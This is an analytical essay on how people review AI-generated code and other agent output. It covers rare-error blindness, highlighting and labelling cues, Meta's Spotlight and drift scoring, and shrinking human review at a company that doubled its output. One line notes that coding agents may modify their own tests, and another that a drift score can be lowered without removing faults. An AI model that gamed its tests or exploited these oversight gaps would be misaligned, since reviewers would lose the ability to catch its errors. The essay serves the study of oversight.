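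The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Some rare items may have been harder to recognise, so this comparison is only suggestive.

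Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe avoided this difficulty in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) by using the same images twice. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later judged all 100 in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session where half of the cases had cancer.

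Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Many misses occur because people give up sooner and never look at the target, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as detection, as one would expect if people also became more reluctant to report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the displays and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

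The tendency to miss rare targets more often doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find it, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. In some simple searches, letting people correct their previous answer removed the effect, because many of their mistakes had been hasty responses. The same option didn't remove it when people searched realistic X-rays of luggage.

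The calculation for 1,000 agent outputs estimated that reviewers with the list of requirements would catch 33 of the 50 wrong ones, assuming that people stay equally alert when errors are rare. The fall from 88% to 70% of cancers found in Evans's experiment is a shift of 0.65 standard deviations on a normal curve. If rarity had the same effect on people checking an agent, they would catch only about 40% of the wrong outputs, or 20 of the 50. Checking an agent's answer is very different from reading an X-ray, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. But as AI systems improve and errors become rarer, people may become more likely to miss each remaining error.

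Some obvious ways to help people find rare targets have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe's team tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce.

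A software team could copy the remedy that worked by starting each review session with a few changes that contain known faults and telling reviewers which ones they missed. The team would have to keep those changes out of the product and accept that reviewers would afterwards reject some sound changes. Adding a second reviewer may not help much, given the poor result for two searchers, although two people who check separately may do better than two who work together.

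### When a cue helps overall

Whether a cue raises detection overall depends on three numbers. Let s be the share of errors that the cue marks, m the share of marked errors that reviewers catch, and u the share of unmarked errors that they catch. Their detection rate is then:

H = s × m + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a change contains 100 errors, reviewers would catch 50 of them without any cue, and a tool marks 80 of them. The table shows two possible results.

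| Condition | Marked errors caught (of 80) | Unmarked errors caught (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 40 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50 |
| Cue with a large benefit | 56 (70%) | 6 (30%) | 62 |
| Cue with a small benefit | 44 (55%) | 4 (20%) | 48 |

There are four times as many marked errors as unmarked ones, so the cue helps overall if the gain for marked errors is more than a quarter of the loss for unmarked ones. For example, a gain of 20 percentage points easily makes up for a loss of 20, but a gain of 5 doesn't make up for a loss of 30.

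If the tool marked fewer errors, it would need a larger gain on the ones it marked. If reviewers caught 70% of marked errors and 30% of unmarked ones, a tool that marked 50 of 100 errors would leave the total caught unchanged at 50. A tool that marked 40 would reduce the total to 46, because reviewers would catch 28 of the marked errors and 18 of the other 60.

Errors also differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to find. The errors a cue marks are likely to be mostly local, because software can detect those by checking a single place. Suppose that without a cue reviewers would catch 60% of 80 local errors and 30% of 20 cross-part errors, or 54 in total. With the cue, they catch 70% of the local errors and 10% of the cross-part errors, or 58 in total. But if a missed cross-part error does five times as much harm as a missed local one, the total harm from missed errors rises from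 102 units to 114. A team that counted only the errors caught would not see this increase and would adopt the cue.

### Highlights based on a model's uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A tool can therefore highlight the improbable tokens in generated code without running a separate check. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (first posted in 2023), compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to need to edit. Highlighting likely edits helped programmers, but highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlights.

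One reason may be that a token's probability partly reflects how many acceptable ways there are to continue. When a model names a new variable, "total" and "amount" may be equally good choices, so each gets a modest probability even though neither is a mistake. The same model could assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong multiplication. Similarly, in a generated report, a model may split the probability between "costs fell" and "costs dropped" but assign nearly all of it to a wrong percentage.

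Predictions of likely edits come closer to what a reviewer needs, but if they are based on programmers' past edits, they will tend to mark the kinds of error that programmers already notice. They could save time on those errors but do little to help reviewers find the ones that people usually overlook.

Neither method can highlight something the model didn't write, such as a report's missing chapter or the web shop's unchanged invoice module.

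### Labelling code as AI-written

The simplest cue about AI output is a label that identifies it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of the label from that of code quality by using only human-written code. They took the code from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and added faults. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. Two of the files contained segments labelled as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that the same segment was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others.

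The label made people look at code for longer, mainly when the code was slow to review anyway. A 6-line segment that took about 15 seconds without the label took 5 seconds more with it. A 25-line segment took 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for the shortest and simplest segments.

Khojah and colleagues also measured saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no measurable effect on the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that the label made reviews longer but not more thorough.

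This conclusion depends on treating the length of the jumps as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a condition three times in small steps may understand it better than someone who reads it once, even though their jumps could be equally long. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. In their own experiment, Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to score whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

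Interviews suggest that the label affected what some people looked for. Twenty participants said they had reviewed all the code the same way, but the other twelve had applied different criteria. People who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked labelled code for readability and style, while people who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. In the web shop, a trusting reviewer might spend extra time on the conversion function and still not check whether 10 was the right number.

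If an agent has written the whole project, a label marks everything, so it also can't help reviewers choose where to look. It might only make the review longer. The 25-line segment took about 25 seconds to look at without the label and 40 with it. At those rates, looking at 5,000 lines would take about 133 minutes with labels, up from 83 without them.

The most useful part of the label may have been the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, which the researchers added for realism. Fourteen participants used it in their reviews. Some treated it as documentation and read it before the code. Others treated it as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it. For instance, one function converted Celsius to Kelvin but its description mentioned Fahrenheit, and the prompt showed which was intended. But a prompt that mentions only catalogue prices in cents gives the reviewer no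 reason to think of invoices.

### How Spotlight selects code

A language model can also write a critique that points to a place in the code and explains what may be wrong with it. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system of this kind developed largely at Meta. One of its parts, Spotlight, picks out the few regions of a large diff that most need a person's attention. It works in five steps:

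1. It collects the diff, its title and summary, the full contents of the changed files, and the rules of the software framework in use.
2. A language model looks for possible problems in five categories, giving priority to correctness, security and performance, and proposes regions to review.
3. A second pass checks each proposal. The claim must be correct, fit the purpose of the change and the framework's rules, lead to a clear action, and be worth a senior engineer's attention. Spotlight drops any proposal that fails one of these tests.
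4. Spotlight gives each remaining region a category, a severity (error, warning or information), and an explanation with advice on what to check.
5. It sorts the regions by severity and shows the top few.

The priorities come from an analysis of what human reviewers ask for. In a set of 18,000 useful human reviews, about 44% of comments concerned correctness, 19% security and 7% best practices. Among comments from an existing AI reviewer, the shares were about 26%, 2% and 31%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewer, because the human set contained only comments that had led to changes, while the AI set contained comments whether or not they had. The AI comments that engineers had acted on were on much the same subjects as the human ones.

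Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight on 298 real diffs written with AI assistants. Human reviewers had found at least one problem in 208 of them. The other 90 were final versions that had drawn no further comments after their authors fixed earlier problems. The table gives results for the 208 diffs in which reviewers had found problems.

| Measure | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
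| Diffs flagged as needing a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Diffs with a top-five finding in the right place | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Known problems found | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a known problem | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Time to the first result | 336 s | 55 s |

Spotlight did better than the other system on every measure and was much faster. But for about nine in ten diffs with a known problem, none of its top five findings was in the right place. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5, so a version with a newer model may do better. In the worked example, if reviewers caught 70% of marked errors and 30% of unmarked ones, a cue that marked only 10% of errors would reduce overall detection from 50% to 34%.

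The figures suggest that Spotlight's higher share of flagged diffs comes from a greater readiness to flag, not from better discrimination, as Maddila and colleagues claim. Spotlight was right about whether to comment on 59.4% of the 298 diffs, and the existing reviewer on 45.4%. If these are simple averages, Spotlight stayed silent on only about 62% of the 90 clean diffs, while the existing reviewer stayed silent on 95%. That gives a d′, a measure of discrimination, of about 0.5 for Spotlight and 0.9 for the existing reviewer. Of the roughly 155 diffs that Spotlight flagged, 78% had a known problem, only slightly more than the 70% in the whole set.

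Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real faults that the human reviewers missed. The benchmark measures agreement with human comments, so a tool gets no credit for finding faults that people overlooked, which is where reviewers need the most help. It also leaves out problems that a reviewer couldn't have identified from the diff alone, so it would not have included the web shop's invoice fault.

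### Critiques of the whole change

The same system also compares what the developer wanted with what the agent did. One model infers the developer's intentions from the conversation with the agent, the linked documents and the description of the change, without access to the code. Another describes the code changes in ordinary language, without access to the conversation or the description. A third compares the two accounts and gives the change a "drift" score from 0 to 100, which rises with unmet intentions and harmful additions.

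Keeping the accounts separate is a sensible precaution against describing what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. On 118 diffs that people had also scored, the system's score matched theirs on a five-level scale 64% of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by one level. It was good at recognising changes that matched the request or missed it badly, but it identified only 35% of those with moderate drift, such as changes that meet some requests only partly. The web shop agent's change might get a low drift score, because the request was for prices in cents and the code stores them that way. The agent did not update the code that uses those prices, but the system would detect this only if the inferred intentions included that update.

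The form of a critique may affect how much harm it does when it is wrong. Radiologists make more mistakes with an incorrect AI result than with no AI, but they make fewer of these mistakes when the AI also outlines the area it considers suspicious, which gives them something specific to check. Spotlight's regions and explanations also give reviewers something specific to check, while a drift score alone requires reviewers to take more on trust. But a specific explanation can also mislead, as the green ticks beside an agent's requirements may have done.

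During a rollout in spring 2026, Maddila and colleagues measured engineers' approval and behaviour, not whether any of these aids helped them catch more errors. Engineers approved of the inferred intentions in 101 of the 112 cases they rated. Among 193 diffs that authors revised, drift scores fell by 5.76 points more when the authors could see the score. Those who could see it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The drift score is also the system's own measure, and authors who can see it can work on lowering it without necessarily removing more faults.

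The rollout also let some authors approve their own changes without a colleague reviewing them first. Nobody has attributed a defect to such a change since the launch, but defects can take a long time to appear. Engineers later undid 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues consider the difference acceptable for an early version, and it may be due to chance. A team would need about 6,500 self-reviewed changes to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate had really doubled.

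An author can take this route when the drift score is low and Spotlight has highlighted nothing, so the lack of highlights helps determine whether a colleague looks at the code at all. Mammogram readers, by contrast, still examined the image themselves when they saw no marks. Spotlight raised no concerns about 42% of the benchmark diffs in which human reviewers had found a problem.

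## Observation of reviewers at work

Field studies can show how much people have to review, what they skip, and which shortcuts they take, but they can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors real work contains.

### Twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

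Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use may not explain the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

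The company's total output grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing it grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

Individual developers describe even larger increases. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading all of it would take between 4 and 17 hours a week at the 20 to 40 lines a minute that Long and colleagues cite.

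### How the company kept up

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues also found that the share with a written comment from a human reviewer, not just a silent approval, fell from about 39% to 21%.

The company had about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. Multiplying those shares by these totals gives a rough number for each kind of review.

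| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but silent approvals nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have just clicked the button. The company's logs don't show which. An AI reviewer may also have raised a problem already, leaving the person with less to say. The fall in comments is therefore only a rough sign that people were reading less closely.

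Review time is just as hard to interpret. After adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. think this is a sign that reviewers were more engaged. However, review time includes time spent waiting for someone to return to the pull request, and AI may have written the more complicated changes.

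The company's overall figures understate how long people wait for a full review. In 2025, the time from first commit to merging rose to 66 hours or more for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, then fell. Among pull requests with a commented review, this figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure fell because more pull requests were merged without a commented review.

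### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. At this company, reverts didn't become a larger share of pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as stable. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects.

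A simple formula shows why a flat revert rate doesn't prove that reviewers were still catching errors. Let e be the share of changes that are faulty, H the detection rate, and v the share of accepted faults that someone later notices and reverts. Then:

revert rate = e × (1 − H) × v

If 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of them, and the team later reverts a fifth of those that get through, the revert rate is 1%. The table shows two other combinations that give the same rate.

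| Situation | Faulty changes (e) | Caught in review (H) | Accepted faults reverted (v) | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Reviewers catch less, and the team reverts fewer faults | 10% | 25% | 13.3% | 1% |
| Reviewers catch less, but the code is better | 6.7% | 25% | 20% | 1% |

In the second row, 7.5% of all changes are faulty and accepted, up from 5%. This could happen if the team found it easier to have an agent repair a fault than to undo the whole change. In the third row, the share is still 5%, even though reviewers catch half as many of the errors they see. Readers can't use the revert rate to tell these situations apart.

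In the web shop, someone would soon notice a lamp invoiced at 1,999 euros. But the team would probably correct the invoice module instead of undoing the catalogue's conversion to cents, so the fault would appear in the logs as a bug fix. Bug fixes did grow faster than other work at He's company. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes each as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

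He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They checked whether developers tended to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks. Developers were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature. This check would miss a fault that another developer repaired, or one that surfaced a month later.

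The number of faults, which is what affects customers, can also grow while the rate stays flat. If 1% of changes need reverting and the company makes 3.1 times as many changes, it has 3.1 times as many to revert.

### How developers choose what to check

Logs record an approval but not the reasons for it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results. They talked most about reviewing and rarely watched an agent work.

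One developer described opening the diff, forming an overall impression, and going to the most important changes before the smaller ones. An overview+detail display suits this order well, but only for the parts the diff includes.

How closely people read code depended on its purpose. One developer approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked when deciding how to combine it with other systems. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

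Developers understood an agent's code less well than code they had written themselves, and one spent a long time working out how to adjust a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. A display that marked what had changed since the last review could save some of this work.

Many developers therefore took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Such tests are a weak guarantee in the web shop. A test might give the invoice function a price of 19.99 and check that it prints 19.99 euros. The test would still pass after the conversion, because it never reads a price from the catalogue. Coding agents may also modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out.

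Another shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. A plan is a convenient overview, but the agent writes it before doing the work, so it can't show where the agent later did something different. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants accepted wrong answers even with a flowchart of the agent's actual steps.

Developers also tried to make review easier by dividing work into small tasks that they could test separately. Each diff then involved fewer files, which should make local errors easier to see but may help less with errors that span several parts of the code. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later, and made a different decision elsewhere. A reviewer could approve each part separately without noticing that they conflict.

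Interviews are good at revealing such practices and the reasons for them, but 17 people are too few to show how common the practices are. Dhanorkar and colleagues held the interviews in July and August 2025. They suggest that developers seldom watched agents because the tasks were short. People who give agents a day's work may behave differently.

More recent accounts describe developers delegating some review to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers delegated review more extensively than any other part of supervision. Some still read the code themselves after several rounds of agent review because they thought people and agents catch different errors. Others kept some of the supervision to maintain their own understanding.

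In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase. Yet 11 preferred to check in only at important milestones. These answers don't measure how many bugs actually pass review.

### Choosing among AI-graded answers

In a study by Faas and colleagues, experts checked AI-graded student answers, then discussed what had worked and designed paper mock-ups of a better interface.

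The reviewers felt better about three other approaches than about checking every answer. One was to use the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. Another was to make sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. The third was to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

Each approach is a way of deciding what deserves attention, like the importance term in Furnas's formula, and each misses some errors. A reviewer who looks only for undeserved points will miss students who deserved more. Checking mainly borderline cases makes sense if a mark there decides whether a student passes, but large mistakes can occur anywhere. Choosing the enjoyable answers is the hardest to justify as a way of sampling, since nothing suggests that the AI makes most of its mistakes there.

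The experts wanted a clear description of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers and the AI. Workshops like these help identify what an interface should offer, but a paper mock-up can't show whether people would catch more errors with the finished interface.

### AI comments in review tools

A typical code review page has a list of the changed files and a diff for each one. If the list stays beside the diffs, the page is an overview+detail display. AI reviewers add their comments to this page.

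*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) summarises a survey of 16 popular AI review tools for GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The survey sorted the tools by whether they comment on a whole pull request, a file or a hunk, which is a block of neighbouring changes within a file. In terms of display, these levels do different jobs:

- A comment on the whole pull request is an overview in words.
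- A comment on a file can help the reviewer decide whether to open it.
- A comment on a hunk is a cue that draws attention to particular lines, as Meta's Spotlight does.

The comments would support semantic zooming if a reviewer could open the first kind to reach the second, and then the third. Listing comments at all three levels separately would not be enough, because the reviewer would have to work out how they relate.

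The survey covered more than 22,000 AI comments in 178 projects. Comments were most effective when they were short, included code, and had been requested. The researchers used a language model to detect whether developers had acted on the comments, which is a reasonable measure of usefulness but not of correctness. Developers who request a review may also be more willing to follow its advice, whether it is right or wrong.

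*Intuition to Evidence* also reports an experiment in which a team tested its own AI review assistant with more than 200 engineers. The assistant reduced average review time by 23% per pull request and by 40% per line of code. The difference may mean that engineers with the assistant reviewed longer changes. Both figures measure only time, which also falls when reviewers read less of the code.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all pull request comments. Late in the study, the company also began to let some pull requests through on AI review alone. The researchers worked independently of the company, so their figures are better evidence of how far automated review has spread than a tool maker's claims. The figures don't show how many errors the automated reviewers caught, or whether people would have caught the same ones.

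### A fisheye editor in daily use

A laboratory experiment can show that a display helps with set tasks, but not whether people would choose to keep using it. Jakobsen and Hornbæk therefore gave their fisheye code editor to ten professional programmers, who used it in their own work for several weeks. The researchers logged its use and collected short reports from the programmers during the working day (experience sampling). Once the programmers had some experience with the editor, the researchers interviewed them and analysed videos of them thinking aloud as they worked.

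The programmers used the fisheye view about as often as other tools in their programming environment, and for several kinds of work. However, Jakobsen reports that they also went through periods of not using it, and that they didn't find it useful for debugging or writing new code.

In the 2006 experiment, people completed tasks 18% faster on average with the fisheye view. The tasks involved finding and understanding code, which the view was designed to help with. Ordinary programming includes a good deal of other work, so the average benefit in daily use was probably smaller. The field study can't show how large it was, because the programmers were all doing different jobs and nobody repeated a job with an ordinary editor.

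Reviewing an agent's work is mostly reading, so it resembles the laboratory tasks more than programming did in 2009. A reviewer might therefore find a fisheye view useful for more of the day than those programmers did. But if the agent's code fails and the reviewer has to find out why, the reviewer is debugging, and the programmers preferred other tools for that.

Jakobsen also found that people seemed to lack proficiency with fisheye views regardless of the research method, so even several weeks of daily use may not be enough to master one.

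The field study examined adoption and use, not errors. Frequent use is a good sign that a tool is worth having, but it doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes.

### Three months of checking an AI assistant

Review can also become tedious over time, which short experiments are unlikely to reveal. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, besides teaching and grading, every tutor had to review at least five anonymous conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and explain how the assistant should have behaved.

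There were 159 students and 2,493 interactions over the term. At the required minimum of five reviews a week each, eight tutors would complete 480 reviews in twelve weeks. That is about a fifth of the interactions, if each one was a separate conversation.

The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. At the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors described the work as boring and tiring. They could choose how to do it and found the workload manageable, but didn't know whether their comments made any difference. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

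| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show a conversation to one another | Felt a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Valued it but wanted feedback more often |
| Change to the assistant | Applied common themes from their earlier comments | Saw more purpose in the work but wanted continuous changes |
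| Save for later | Let tutors return to a conversation | Discussed it little, though one used it to get advice |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a problem | Discussed it little, though some used it to make more specific corrections |

The filter made the work more interesting, but it could also affect which errors the tutors found. If everyone chose long conversations because they were more stimulating, a recurring mistake in short ones would go unnoticed. The findings would also give a poor estimate of how often the assistant made mistakes. A team could avoid this by assigning some conversations at random and letting reviewers choose the rest.

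The tutors also noticed that they contradicted themselves. One saw the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Nobody had clearly specified how the assistant should behave, such as how much help to give before a student had tried the exercise. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but that someone responsible for the system has to set the standard.

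The tutors still doubted their impact after the changes. Their comments had altered the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. Even a better display therefore had little effect to show.

Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But all six changes were made at once, there was no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. The study also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found, so it can't show whether more satisfying work led to better checking.

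To make the work less repetitive, the tutors suggested grouping similar conversations and commenting on each group once. Faas and colleagues add that a tool could summarise the behaviour in each group, so that reviewers work at a higher level. This would be a form of semantic zooming if reviewers could open a group to read its conversations. Working from summaries would let eight people cover far more of the 2,493 interactions, but they would read fewer in full and rely on the summaries to include anything unusual.
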